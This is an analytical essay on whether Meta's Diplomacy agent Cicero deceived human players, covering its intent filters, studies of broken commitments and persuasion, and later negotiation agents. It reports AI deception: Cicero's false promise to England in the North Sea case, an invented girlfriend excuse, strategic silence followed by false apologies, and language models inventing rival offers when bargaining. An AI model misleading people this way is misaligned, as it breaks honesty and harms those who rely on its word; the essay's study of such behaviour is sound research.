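This is how much the sender gains if the recipient plays the proposed action *â*ᵢ instead of its own plan *a*ᵢ, while the sender plays *a*ⱼ. The value filter also measures what the sender would gain from the recipient's response, but it estimates how likely each response is as well. The researchers calculated this gain for messages between people, with no record of anyone's intent.

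The reply is convincing for the value filter. The intent alone doesn't fully explain a message, but the missing part is a short list of numbers that Cicero already has. Reading the list wouldn't take long, since the filter would act on only about 19 messages in an average game.

A log would help less with the rest of the filtering, because for a draft that the nonsense classifiers rejected, it would show up to 16 probabilities without the reasons behind them. Those classifiers discarded more than half of Cicero's drafts, so they affected what other players read much more than the value filter did.

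## Whether Cicero's moves matched its messages

The filters compared each draft message with Cicero's plan at that moment. Cicero's moves could still differ from its messages if the plan changed before the deadline.

### Plans that changed after the message

Cicero replanned after every message and played its latest intent, so a promise could go out of date before the deadline. Suppose Cicero is France and tells England it will move its army from Belgium to Holland. Germany then makes an offer that raises the expected score of a move to Burgundy. Cicero replans and sends the army to Burgundy instead, even though its message to England matched its plan when it was sent.

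The pace of the league games made this more likely. To keep Cicero responsive, Bakhtin and colleagues gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used another to keep the orders up to date, with all of the machines working independently.

Normally, any incoming message made Cicero abandon its draft and start again. In a busy blitz game it might never have finished one, so the team let only messages from the draft's recipient interrupt it. If Cicero was writing to England when a message from Germany changed the orders, the draft could still go out. The team called such messages "slightly stale", and they could already be false when Cicero sent them.

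Nothing in the design specifically prompted Cicero to correct an earlier message when its plan changed. The message scheduler didn't take the intents as input, so it couldn't respond directly to a change of plan. If the plan changed in the last few seconds, Cicero had no time to write about it. The anchor policy did take the old promise as input, which made the promised orders more probable, but a small gain in expected score could outweigh this effect.

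### Twenty-four games with people

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* is the one large independent test of how often this happened. It covers 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats. The people and Cicero together sent 27,665 messages. Games usually lasted 14 movement turns, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn, twice the time allowed in the league. Unlike the league players, these people knew that a machine was playing.

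The human players entered their planned moves before each negotiation, and the researchers logged Cicero's intents. The humans also marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie. A parser then extracted the moves that each message mentioned. If England proposed that Germany move to Sweden and Germany answered "Sure", the exchange counted as a German promise to make that move.

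Let *m* be a move that player *i* tells player *j* it will make, and *F*ᵢ the orders that *i* finally submits. The test for a broken commitment is

BC(*m*, *F*ᵢ) = 1 if *m* ∉ *F*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

If Germany agrees to go to Sweden, the result is 1 whether it then attacks Norway or goes to Denmark because France has suddenly become a threat. The formula doesn't include what Germany was planning when it wrote the message.

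The table gives the counts for each kind of sender and recipient. The last column is an estimate that corrects for the detector's mistakes and doesn't come from the study.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Share flagged | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 0.5% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 0.3% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
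| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

By this measure, Cicero's moves matched its messages more often than people's did. The gap between 0.76% and the human rates would not easily arise by chance if every message were an independent observation. But messages from the same game aren't independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of messages suggests.

### How far to trust the count

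Experts checked 4,792 messages and judged 28 of them to be lies. The detector had flagged 20 of those 28, a recall of 0.71. It had also flagged 19 of the other 4,764 messages, so about half of its flags were false alarms (a precision of 0.51).

One false alarm came from a conditional promise. Turkey offered a deal if Italy would retreat from Serbia into Budapest, and Italy replied that it would if it was dislodged. The parser interpreted this as a promise to move to Serbia, and the detector flagged Italy for not moving there.

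False alarms matter more for a player who rarely breaks a promise. If *p* is the true share of broken commitments, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share it flags is

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

With *r* at 0.71 and *f* at 0.4%, this gives the last column of the table. The correction widens the gap between Cicero and people because false alarms make up a larger share of Cicero's total. But it relies on only 19 false alarms, and with that uncertainty, Cicero's rate toward people could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.7%. It also assumes that the detector makes mistakes equally often on Cicero's messages and people's, and the study doesn't report separate error rates for the two.

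A bigger problem is that all these rates are shares of all messages, including greetings, questions and complaints, which can't break a promise. The study doesn't report how many promises each side made. If one message in five contained a promise about a move, the raw rates would mean Cicero broke about 4% of its promises to people, and people broke 6% to 8% of theirs. The researchers describe Cicero's talk as more transactional than people's. If that means it made promises in a larger share of its messages, the gap per promise is wider than the gap per message.

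Cicero also sent more messages, about 205 per seat in each game compared with 107 for a person. The detector flagged 1.3 broken commitments per seat for Cicero and 1.4 for people, but more messages also produce more false alarms. Using corrected rates, the estimates are roughly 0.7 for Cicero and 1.4 for people, so Cicero probably broke fewer promises per game.

The study doesn't show how many of the 53 flagged messages to people were already false when Cicero sent them. The researchers had Cicero's intents, but they used them to measure persuasion and compared promises only with the final orders. Comparing each flagged message with the intent behind it would separate errors in wording from later changes of plan. Errors in wording alone could explain all 53. In the filter's calibration set, about 0.9% of the messages that passed contradicted their intents, and at that rate 6,960 messages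 would include about 63 contradictions. Some of those would have involved the recipient's moves, which this test doesn't count.

When people's moves didn't match their messages, the evidence suggests that their plans had changed. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages from people and judged 16 to be lies. The senders had marked only three of those 16 as lies, so in most cases they either changed their minds later or didn't consider the message a lie.

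### Why players suspected Cicero more

People marked 1,005 of Cicero's messages (14.4%) as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages they received from other people. The detector flagged about one of Cicero's messages to people as a broken promise for every 19 that players marked as lies.

Most of these suspicions had little to do with broken promises. In a check of 1,868 received messages, players had marked 289 as lies, and experts agreed with five of them. The experts found 12 lies in total, so the players missed seven, but marking 289 messages at random would have caught only about two.

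Players may have distrusted Cicero because they could tell it was a machine. Their guesses about which player was Cicero had an F-score of 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 by the end of the game, where 1 is perfect. In 42 survey responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the AI players had. The 14.4% may therefore be too high for the league players of 2022.

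The quality of the messages probably contributed too. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) quotes Jonathan May, one of the study's researchers, calling what Cicero says over a game "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing". This is compatible with the study's count of broken promises, because most messages promise nothing about the sender's own moves. If Cicero praises an alliance it isn't pursuing, or recommends a plan and then objects to it, a player has good reason to be suspicious, but the detector has no broken promise to flag.

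People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked 273 messages to Cicero and 45 to other people as lies. The study divides both numbers by all 7,395 human messages, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. Dividing instead by the number of messages sent to each kind of recipient gives 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller but still large difference. The researchers suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

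### Promises Cicero avoided making

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, says it stopped writing to a player once it had settled on a plan that the player would dislike (in an account published in *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). He says it sometimes did the same when an ally turned down its proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero. While silent, Cicero made no new commitments to that player that its moves could break.

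On the next turn, Cicero would often apologize for not having seen the message in time and say that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra supposes that it learned this from people, who often write such things after a silence. Players frequently accepted the excuse, at least the first time, and kept working with Cicero.

The detector would miss all of this, because Cicero sends no message to compare with its orders while it is silent, and the apology concerns a past turn. So part of Cicero's low rate may come from staying quiet on the turns when a person would have made a false promise, though the study doesn't measure how much.

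Zijlstra's explanation of the silence doesn't quite fit the published design. He says Cicero wrote several honest drafts and the filter for strategic value rejected them all. According to the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues, that filter removed at most three of eight drafts, so it couldn't have silenced Cicero by itself. The other filters might have rejected the rest, or the message scheduler might not have triggered a reply.

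The count also leaves out promises about alliances. In one game, Turkey proposed an alliance, and the person playing Italy agreed on the condition that Turkey not build too many fleets. Italy was deceiving Turkey, but the agreement named no move, and the detector missed it. The parser also looked back only one message, so it could miss an agreement reached over a longer exchange. A low average also doesn't show whether a particular case was deceptive, such as the betrayals that *AI Deception* (2023) calls premeditated.

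### Persuading people to change their moves

To measure persuasion, the researchers compared the moves a player had planned before the talks with the ones it finally played. Let *m* now be a move that player *i* suggests to player *j*, and let *I*ⱼ be the orders *j* had planned before the talks. Then

Per(*I*ⱼ, *m*, *F*ⱼ) = 1 if *m* ∈ *F*ⱼ and *m* ∉ *I*ⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

If Germany planned to move to the North Sea but went to Sweden after England suggested it, England is credited with the change. The detector was better at identifying such cases, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

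Cicero and people both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts on other people and 8.6% of their attempts on Cicero. Cicero succeeded with people 10.9% of the time and with copies of itself 7.0% of the time.

The test may be somewhat unfair to Cicero. Its planner chose the recipient's half of an intent from moves that the recipient was already fairly likely to make. When Cicero proposed a move that the player had already planned, the formula couldn't count it as persuasion. If such proposals still counted as attempts, they lowered Cicero's success rate. Players also often knew which of their partners were machines, and may have ignored good suggestions for that reason. Even so, a human player's suggestion was about twice as likely as one of Cicero's to change another person's move, a gap probably too wide for these problems to explain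 entirely.

### How much the talk changed Cicero's moves

For a different measure, Bakhtin and colleagues took positions from the league games and compared several sets of orders for Cicero's seat, keeping everyone else's orders the same. The table shows averages per game. A support is effective if the result would have been different without it, and coordinated if the other player made the supported move.

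| Orders | Support moves for other players | Effective supports | Coordinated support moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, as played | 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Cicero, before the turn's talks | 3.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus, ignoring all messages | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Human players | 4.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

(The last two counts include support that other players gave to the player in question, so dividing one column by another doesn't give a success rate.)

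Talking during the turn gained Cicero 21 extra coordinated support moves over the 40 games, or about one every two games. Even before a turn's talks began, Cicero could read the conversations from earlier turns, which may be part of why it did better than Diplodocus.

This comparison measures how conversation affected Cicero's orders, but not how Cicero influenced the other players. It keeps their orders as submitted, after they had read Cicero's messages. Without those messages, they might have coordinated with Cicero less often, so the full effect of talking could be larger than half a support move per game.

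To test whether message content mattered, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven seats. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three wrote normally in 60 games and could send only messages about game actions in another 60. In the remaining 60, their messages were replaced with random ones from old human games, matched by country and year.

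The kind of message Cicero sent made no measurable difference to how many supply centers it held at the end of the game. Restricting messages to game actions gained it 0.2 centers compared with sending random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Cicero did about as well with messages from an unrelated game as with its own, at least when the recipients were other copies of Cicero.

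Taking part in the conversation still helped in the team's own simulations. A version of Cicero that neither sent messages nor considered them when planning scored 10.5% against six ordinary copies, where an equal share is 14.3%. But these tests found no benefit from careful wording. Neither experiment had human readers, who are more likely to notice when a message makes no sense.

### Whether honesty was cheap

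Honesty puts a player at a disadvantage when a lie would have worked. In the 24 games, people took up about one in nine of Cicero's suggestions and suspected one in seven of its messages, which means many lies from Cicero would have failed. It won 20 of those games anyway. The researchers attribute this to its strategy, and their other results support that explanation. People playing Austria finished with an average of one supply center, while Cicero averaged 7.9 as Austria.

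Cicero chose its move first and then wrote about it, so its promises usually matched its best move at the time. If a clearly better move appeared before the deadline, the planner could switch to it. Cicero's low rate of broken commitments therefore probably means that its best move usually stayed the same between the message and the deadline, and is only weak evidence that Cicero would keep a promise when a better move was available.

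Zijlstra argues that honesty makes strategic sense in Diplomacy because every lie makes the next one harder to believe. That is a good reason to have built Cicero as the team did, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that its planner didn't account for later trust.

The evidence that honesty did little to hurt Cicero's results is still indirect, because nobody in these experiments played against a version of Cicero built to lie. The evidence is weaker for the league, where unsuspecting players might have believed more of what Cicero wrote. A well-timed lie could have gained Cicero more in those games, so its commitment to honest messages might have lowered its score somewhat.

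### Cicero's planner as a lie detector and an adviser

The lie detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built in 2025 suggests a more direct way to measure temptation. Besides the sender's edge, it uses Cicero's value function to calculate two other quantities. Suppose player *j* proposes that *i* play *â*ᵢ and promises to play *â*ⱼ in return. The bait is what *i* gains by accepting, if *j* keeps the promise:

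*u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ).

The switch is what *i* loses if it accepts and *j* plays *a*ⱼ instead:

*u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ).

An offer with a large bait and a large switch is both attractive and dangerous. A similar calculation could show how much Cicero gave up by being honest. For each promise it kept, one would compare its expected score from the promised move with its expected score from the best betrayal. If the difference was nearly always close to zero, Cicero gave up little by keeping its word.

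The researchers also ran the detector on a sample of messages from Meta's collection of about 40,000 webDiplomacy games. It flagged 1.4% of the messages. Human reviewers compared the flagged promises with the senders' final orders and confirmed 73% of them, so confirmed broken promises made up about 1% of the sample, close to the human rates in the 24 games. The true rate is probably higher, because the detector misses many lies. On the earlier set of labeled messages, it caught 19 of the 39 lies that contained a recognizable proposal and none of the other 41 lies. If it also caught about half of the broken promises here, they would make up about 2% of the sample.

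In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) gave players an adviser, Pholus, that showed the moves and messages Cicero would choose in their place and updated them whenever the player sent a message. Forty-one people took part in 12 games. On each turn, the program randomly gave each player advice about moves, messages, both or neither.

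| Players | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Experienced players | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Players new to the game found the moves far more useful than the messages. These rates slightly understate the messages' influence, because players sometimes sent a reworded version of a suggestion. In a statistical model of the centers gained or lost each turn, players did best with both kinds of advice, slightly better than average with moves alone, and worse than average with messages alone. The effects were small. Having no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 centers per turn.

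In one game, Italy had just taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested replies including "I thought you were lying". Italy's player ignored them and asked Turkey, which had an adjacent unit, to support Warsaw. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept the city.

Gu and colleagues also noticed that Pholus could recommend attacking a country with which the player had just shown interest in an alliance. They suspect that the advice reflected Cicero's evaluation of the moves more than the player's intentions. Cicero could also attack a potential ally when it was the one playing, because its planner took the friendly conversation as input but gave it little weight in choosing a move. A player who wanted to keep the alliance could reject Pholus's advice, but nobody checked Cicero's own orders against what it had told its allies.

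## Whether Cicero deceived players, and what its plans can show

Cicero had a low average rate of broken commitments, but the best-known accusation that it deceived players rests on a handful of conversations. Whether it deceived people in those conversations depends on how deception is defined and on what Cicero was planning when it wrote each message. The intents could show what it was planning, but no one outside Meta has them.

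### What Meta's team said about honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that controlling the dialogue through the planner made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", though they add that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

Mike Lewis, a member of the team, made a stronger claim on Twitter in November 2022. He wrote that Cicero is "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". The reference list of *AI Deception* includes this wording, and Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes the rest of the tweet, "sometimes it changes its mind...". The tweet describes the design accurately, but "all" can't be literally true if some messages contradicted Cicero's plans.

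The team repeated the defense in its Reddit session, where one member wrote as MetaAI_Official that Cicero "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff added that it only ever "lied" by accident, which allows that some of its messages were false.

The press sometimes dropped the qualifications. Vice's *Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie* states that Cicero does not lie, although Goff is more careful in the same article. He says Cicero didn't volunteer information without a purpose but would usually answer honestly if asked about its plans. He also says it played better when it didn't lie. Meta's researchers also said this in a news report carried by Prasashan, but they haven't published a comparison between an honest Cicero and a lying one.

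### Broken agreements and an invented girlfriend

*AI Deception*, a 2023 preprint published in the journal Patterns in May 2024, calls Cicero "an expert liar". Peter Park, who led the work, told Courthouse News that his team had found "many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving the human players". The evidence comes from transcripts of Cicero's games.

Park's team holds Cicero to a stricter standard than Lewis did. They count a commitment as honest only if the player means it when making it and then keeps it. They also describe Meta's claim as a promise that Cicero would never intentionally backstab "by attacking its allies". Lewis hadn't promised that, because his tweet allowed for changes of mind.

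One case in *AI Deception* involves a demilitarized zone, a region that two players agree to leave empty. Cicero, playing France, agreed on one with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Because the agreement came first, a single change of plan could explain this, and the paper presents it as a betrayal, not as premeditated. Cicero's intents might not reveal much about the case either, because they cover only the current turn and the next, while a demilitarized zone is usually meant to last longer.

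Offering a demilitarized zone is also something of a courtesy among players. To improve the style of Cicero's first message in a game, Bakhtin and colleagues added two sample messages written by experts to the dialogue model's input. In one published sample, Austria tells Germany it is happy to keep Tyrolia and Bohemia demilitarized. So Cicero may sometimes have offered these zones because friendly openings tend to include them.

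In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia's player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take its guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. *AI Deception* describes this as Cicero explaining its deception, but expecting an attack would also be a sensible reason to change a plan. A higher predicted chance of a Russian attack could well have changed Cicero's orders. But the dialogue model never received those predictions, so if the explanation was true, that was partly luck. A planning log would show the probability Cicero had assigned to a Russian attack.

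Cicero also made a false claim that had nothing to do with moves. Its servers went down for ten minutes during a game, and when it came back, another player asked where it had been. Cicero, playing France, replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, another member of the team, posted the exchange on Twitter.

A change of plan can't explain Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend for its ten-minute absence. But Lewis's rule is about planned actions, so it doesn't cover this message, and the intent contains nothing to compare with it. *AI Deception* attributes the excuse to Cicero's goal of winning by building trust, but imitation is a simpler explanation. People who disappear for ten minutes write things like this, and the planner didn't consider how a message would affect trust on later turns. Blaming the connection would have been true and just as plausible from a human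 player, but the dialogue model's input didn't include the outage.

The team also contributed to the false impression that Cicero was a person. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that they kept quiet about the machine partly to see how well Cicero could pass as human. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, some players had tried to identify the machine so they could attack it.

### Deception with and without an intention

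Park's team defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating text. The definition doesn't require the AI to have beliefs or goals. The team argues that what matters for managing risk is whether the same pattern of behavior would count as deceptive in a person.

Under more traditional definitions, lying means saying something you believe is false because you want the listener to believe it. An appendix to *AI Deception* also gives a looser definition, from the philosopher Roy Sorensen, under which lying is just asserting something you don't believe.

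It's unclear whether Cicero believed anything, but the orders it planned to play were something close to a belief about its own moves. If it promised England support while its intent contained an attack on England, it asserted something that contradicted its plan, which comes close to a lie in Sorensen's sense. The traditional definition of lying also requires an aim to mislead, and the value filter was the only part of Cicero that chose between messages by their predicted effect on the listener.

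The behavioral definition avoids these questions, but it requires deception to be systematic. Park's team describes a few striking cases and doesn't estimate how common they were. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* found that Cicero broke commitments less often than people did. One well-timed false promise can still decide a game, but the lower rate makes "expert liar" hard to defend as a description of how Cicero usually behaved.

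The girlfriend excuse is also an awkward example because it looks a lot like confabulation. *AI Deception* distinguishes deception from confabulation, in which a chatbot makes something up without manipulating anyone.

The paper also discusses Cicero among systems that learned to deceive through training to win games. But Cicero's self-play had no dialogue, so it never rewarded successful lies. Cicero could instead have picked up lying from the human messages it imitated, some of which were lies. Any false promise it made was still false, but it is less likely that Cicero had discovered deception as a way to win.

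### The North Sea messages

Park's team calls the most serious case premeditated. Cicero, again playing France, first discussed an invasion of the North Sea with Germany, including which of them should move there. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Finally, it told Germany to move in and mentioned that England thought it had French support.

The promise to defend England was more definite than it sounds because it required a specific order. All orders take effect at once, so France can't wait to see whether somebody invades. It has to order one of its units to support the English fleet before it knows whether the support is needed. The promise can therefore be checked by looking for that order in the intent.

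*AI Deception* argues that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it made the promise to England after planning the attack with Germany. That sequence rules out a single change of plan. But Cicero replanned after every message, so it might have planned to attack, switched to defending England, and then switched back.

How plausible that is depends on how close the two plans were in value. If the expected scores stay the same, the planner's rule for Cicero's own move, with τ as the anchor policy, favors defending England when

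*u*(defend) − *u*(attack) + 0.003 log(τ(defend)/τ(attack)) > 0.

Suppose the conversation with Germany made attacking three times as likely as defending under the anchor policy, and England's messages then reversed those odds. Cicero would switch plans only if their expected scores differed by less than about 0.0033. Even if the odds went from 28 to 1 for attacking to 28 to 1 for defending, the difference would have to be below 0.01, roughly a sixth of what one extra supply center was worth in the earlier example. Messages can also change the expected scores, for instance by making Germany look less likely to cooperate. Cicero could therefore change plans twice, but only if the two plans had nearly equal expected scores or new information arrived at the right time.

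Cicero might instead have planned the attack all along and written a message that contradicted its plan. The dialogue model was trained on many conversations in which a player agreed to a request for support, including some in which that player was about to attack. The intent-correspondence filter should have rejected such a promise, but it missed about a third of the mismatches in the team's test and was weakest when the planned orders already looked unlikely. If 50 to 180 of Cicero's league messages contradicted their intents, as the team's tests roughly suggest, someone searching the transcripts for deception would probably find a few that looked deliberate.

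Another possible explanation is that the two conversations used different plans. They ran on separate machines, so Cicero could have written its promise from an outdated intent. But drafting a message took well under a minute, so this explanation is most plausible if the messages were very close together. It also requires the older plan to have included defending England, even though Cicero was already discussing an invasion with Germany.

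The explanation closest to the accusation is that Cicero chose its wording for its effect on England. If Cicero's planned orders helped Germany move into the North Sea, the value filter could have scored a draft that reassured England higher than one that led England to defend itself. The filter would then have favored the reassuring message because it gave England a false belief.

However, this filter could only remove drafts. The dialogue model still had to write the false promise, and the promise had to get past the intent-correspondence filter. Bakhtin and colleagues describe that filter as choosing messages that "reinforce the partner's perception that the agent will take its intended action", and a false promise does the opposite. Removing other drafts could therefore have made a contradictory message more likely to be sent, but couldn't have produced it alone.

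The last message to Germany sounds the most damning because it mentions England's mistaken belief. The intent for that message would have contained orders for France and Germany, but nothing about what England believed. The dialogue model could have drawn that detail from the earlier conversation with England, which was also in its input. A human conspirator might write the same message at that point, but it doesn't show whether misleading England was part of the plan when Cicero made the promise.

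The most likely of these explanations seems to be that the message contradicted its plan, though the transcript alone can't confirm this. The team's tests show that such contradictions happened, and this explanation requires only one failure.

### The record that would settle it

The most useful record would show both the intent behind the promise to England and the orders Cicero was planning when it sent the message. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

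| Explanation | Cicero's orders in the intent for the promise | What else the record would show |
|---|---|---|
| The plan changed twice | Defend England | Cicero's current orders also defended England |
| The message contradicted the plan | Help Germany | The intent-correspondence filter let the promise through |
| The conversations used different plans | Defend England | Cicero's current orders already helped Germany |
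| The value filter favored the promise | Help Germany | The filter removed drafts that were more likely to alarm England |

The orders France finally played would not be enough. If it helped Germany, all four explanations would still be possible.

The released material doesn't appear to include this record. The guide to the code and game data on GitHub doesn't mention intents. Bakhtin and colleagues also deposited a single 52.7-megabyte file with the data for their figures and tables on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. Its description doesn't mention intents for individual messages. The files in either release might still contain some.

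Nobody appears to have published a check of these cases against the original intents. Park's team worked from transcripts, and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* logged intents only for its own later games. Goff, who had seen Cicero's plans, said that it meant its messages. His testimony is useful, but he was speaking generally and didn't discuss the North Sea.

An outsider could run the released models on the same position a hundred times. This wouldn't recover the original intent, because the planner samples its candidate orders at random, but it would show how often Cicero planned to defend England at that point. If it almost never did, a double change of plan would look much less likely. The test might still be incomplete, because the public games leave out conversations with players who didn't consent to their release, and the planner took those conversations into account.

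### Whether a plan for the moment is enough

If the record showed that Cicero was planning to defend England when it promised to, Cicero would have followed Lewis's rule, but England would still have good reason to object. An agent that replans after every message could reassure England, offer Germany an attack on England, and reassure England again within a few minutes. Every message could be true when Cicero sent it, and England would still be left with a false belief.

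People usually use "intention" to mean something more stable than Cicero's plans. Someone who promises a friend a lift to the airport and then has to take a child to the hospital will normally call the friend. Nothing in Cicero's design specifically prompted it to tell players when its plans had changed, and its planner gave little weight to what it had already told them. "Changed its mind" accurately describes what the planner did, but the phrase makes Cicero sound more like a person with a good excuse than it was.

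This is a strong objection to using Lewis's rule as a definition of honesty. The rule is still useful because developers can check it by comparing a message with the orders in its intent, without having to decide whether Cicero has beliefs or what England thought. The team made this comparison to test its filter. The behavioral definition is harder to apply because a transcript gives only indirect evidence of what a listener believed.

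The same records could also support a stricter rule. Developers could count how many promised orders were still in Cicero's plan at the deadline, or require it to write to a player whenever a promised order dropped out. They could also make breaking promises costly by having the planner maximize

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 log τ(*a*) − *cB*(*a*),

where *B*(*a*) is the number of promises that the orders *a* would break and *c* is the cost of each. With *c* at 0.06, Cicero would usually need to gain about one supply center, on the earlier example's figures, to justify breaking a promise.

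Such a rule would need a reliable way to recognize promises, which is difficult, as the false alarms in the 24-game study showed. A strict rule could also make Cicero easy to exploit, if another player got it to agree to something and then attacked. The penalty for breaking a promise would have to be low enough for Cicero to defend itself.

### Meta's response

The Guardian asked Meta about *AI Deception* when the journal version came out. In *Is AI lying to me* (2024), a spokesperson called Cicero "purely a research project" and said that its models were trained solely to play Diplomacy and that Meta had no plans to use the research in its products. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson neither disputed the cases nor explained them.

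Others have defended Cicero because it was only playing a game. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Diplomacy AI* compares Cicero's betrayals to a computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization attacking despite a peace treaty, and argues that this is so far removed from real life that it makes little sense to call it deception. The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, and players expect it. That makes Cicero's false promises less blameworthy, but the player controlling England could still lose the North Sea by believing one.

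Bakhtin and colleagues, who developed Cicero, saw a wider risk of manipulation in the method. Cicero's intents were limited to plans in a board game, but they noted that an agent could use the same kind of control to teach someone a skill or to defraud them. They called for more research into preventing misuse before anyone deployed the technology in the real world.

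## Other systems that separate planning from wording

Diplomacy gave Cicero's planner fixed rules, a score and a finite list of legal orders. Most negotiations have less structure, but researchers have still built agents in which one component decides what to communicate and another writes the message. These agents cover haggling, scheduling, trade talks and party games. They differ mainly in what they use as the intent, which largely determines whether anyone can check a message against the plan.

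### Messages defined by beliefs

In the 1990s, engineers tried to give software agents a common language in which every message had a formal meaning. One standard, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), gave messages labels such as "inform" or "request" and defined each label by the sender's beliefs and intentions. An agent selling a bicycle could properly "inform" a buyer that the brakes worked only if it believed this and wanted the buyer to believe it too.

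But nobody can look up what an arbitrary program believes. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) examined how an independent observer could determine whether an agent follows such a definition. In *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, Vieira, Moreira, Wooldridge and colleagues credit 1998 work by Wooldridge and Munindar Singh with the observation that this is impossible in general when the definition refers to mental states. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh proposed defining messages by their social meaning instead, such as what the sender publicly commits itself to.

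This objection doesn't apply to Cicero's developers, because its intent was a list of orders they could look up rather than a belief. The other players were still in the position of Wooldridge's outside observer. They could check only whether Cicero kept its promises, which is closer to the kind of test Singh wanted.

### Haggling with dialogue acts

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that haggle over second-hand goods from Craigslist listings. The agents represent intent as a coarse dialogue act, a label with a price attached if there is one. If a buyer says that $275 is a little high for a ten-year-old television and suggests $150, a parser reduces the message to "propose(price=150)". A manager, usually a small neural network, picks the next act. A generator then finds a sentence that people have used for that kind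 of act and fills in the new price.

The price in the sentence therefore matches the plan automatically, but the act leaves out almost everything else. In one human dialogue, the seller asks for $245 and offers free delivery, and the act records only the $245. The parser also relies on keywords, and treats both "great" and "deal" as signs of agreement. In one published chat, a seller writes "Great. It really is a good deal" before anyone has suggested a price, and the message looks like agreement under those rules.

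Choosing acts instead of words reduced language drift. When He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent that chose words directly, three sentences made up 81.6% of what it wrote, and people rated its human-likeness at 1.7 out of 5. An agent trained for the same reward but choosing acts scored 2.8, and human partners scored 4.3.

The act-based agent still had a bad strategy. It learned to keep repeating its offer because the simulated partner it practiced against gave in after a few turns. Real people got annoyed, and only 22% of its chats ended in a deal. Because the acts were readable, the researchers could fix this by writing a rule. They had a version trained on human dialogues choose the type of act, and made it split the difference whenever it made a counteroffer. That version reached a deal in 75% of chats and scored 3.6 for human-likeness.

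### An offer of $40

Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, replaced the planner with a formula. In their system, OG-Narrator, a buyer with budget *B* and a limit of *t*ₘ turns offers

*p* = (0.5 + 0.5 *t*/*t*ₘ) *B*

on turn *t*, and accepts if the seller asks for *p* or less. A language model, the narrator, puts each offer into words. With a budget of $80 and a limit of ten turns, the offers start at $40 and continue with $44, $48 and $52.

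Language models bargaining without the formula usually opened at 80% to 100% of their budget, so they had little left to gain. In a benchmark of 930 products with ChatGPT as the seller, the formula raised the buyer's deal rate from 26.67% to 88.88%. Phi-2, which is about the size of Cicero's dialogue model and was not trained for chat, completed 47 valid negotiations without the formula and 890 with it.

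This intent is easy to check. A program can look for the price in each of these invented drafts:

| Draft written for "offer $40" | Price offered | Passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you take $40 for the oven?" | $40 | Yes |
| "I could stretch to $45." | $45 | No |
| "Would you take $40? Another shop wants $38." | $40 | Yes |

The other shop in the third draft may not exist, and the check would miss that. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some language models invented alternatives like this when bargaining, o4-mini most of all. The third draft also contains two prices, so the program has to work out which one is the offer. OG-Narrator avoids this by sending the price separately from the sentence. The sentence can't change the formal offer, though it can still mislead the seller.

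Now suppose the intent is "build trust", and the buyer writes that the oven looks well cared for. This might be an attempt to build trust or the kind of thing people write before naming a price. Only an openly rude draft would clearly contradict the intent, and two careful readers could disagree about most of the others. Even if they agreed about the wording, whether the message built any trust would depend on the seller.

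A developer could replace "build trust" with something more specific, such as "raise the offer to $44 and ask for nothing in return". A program could then check the price and perhaps whether the buyer asked for anything. It still couldn't check whether the purpose was to build trust, and the log would be misleading if the buyer would have raised its offer anyway.

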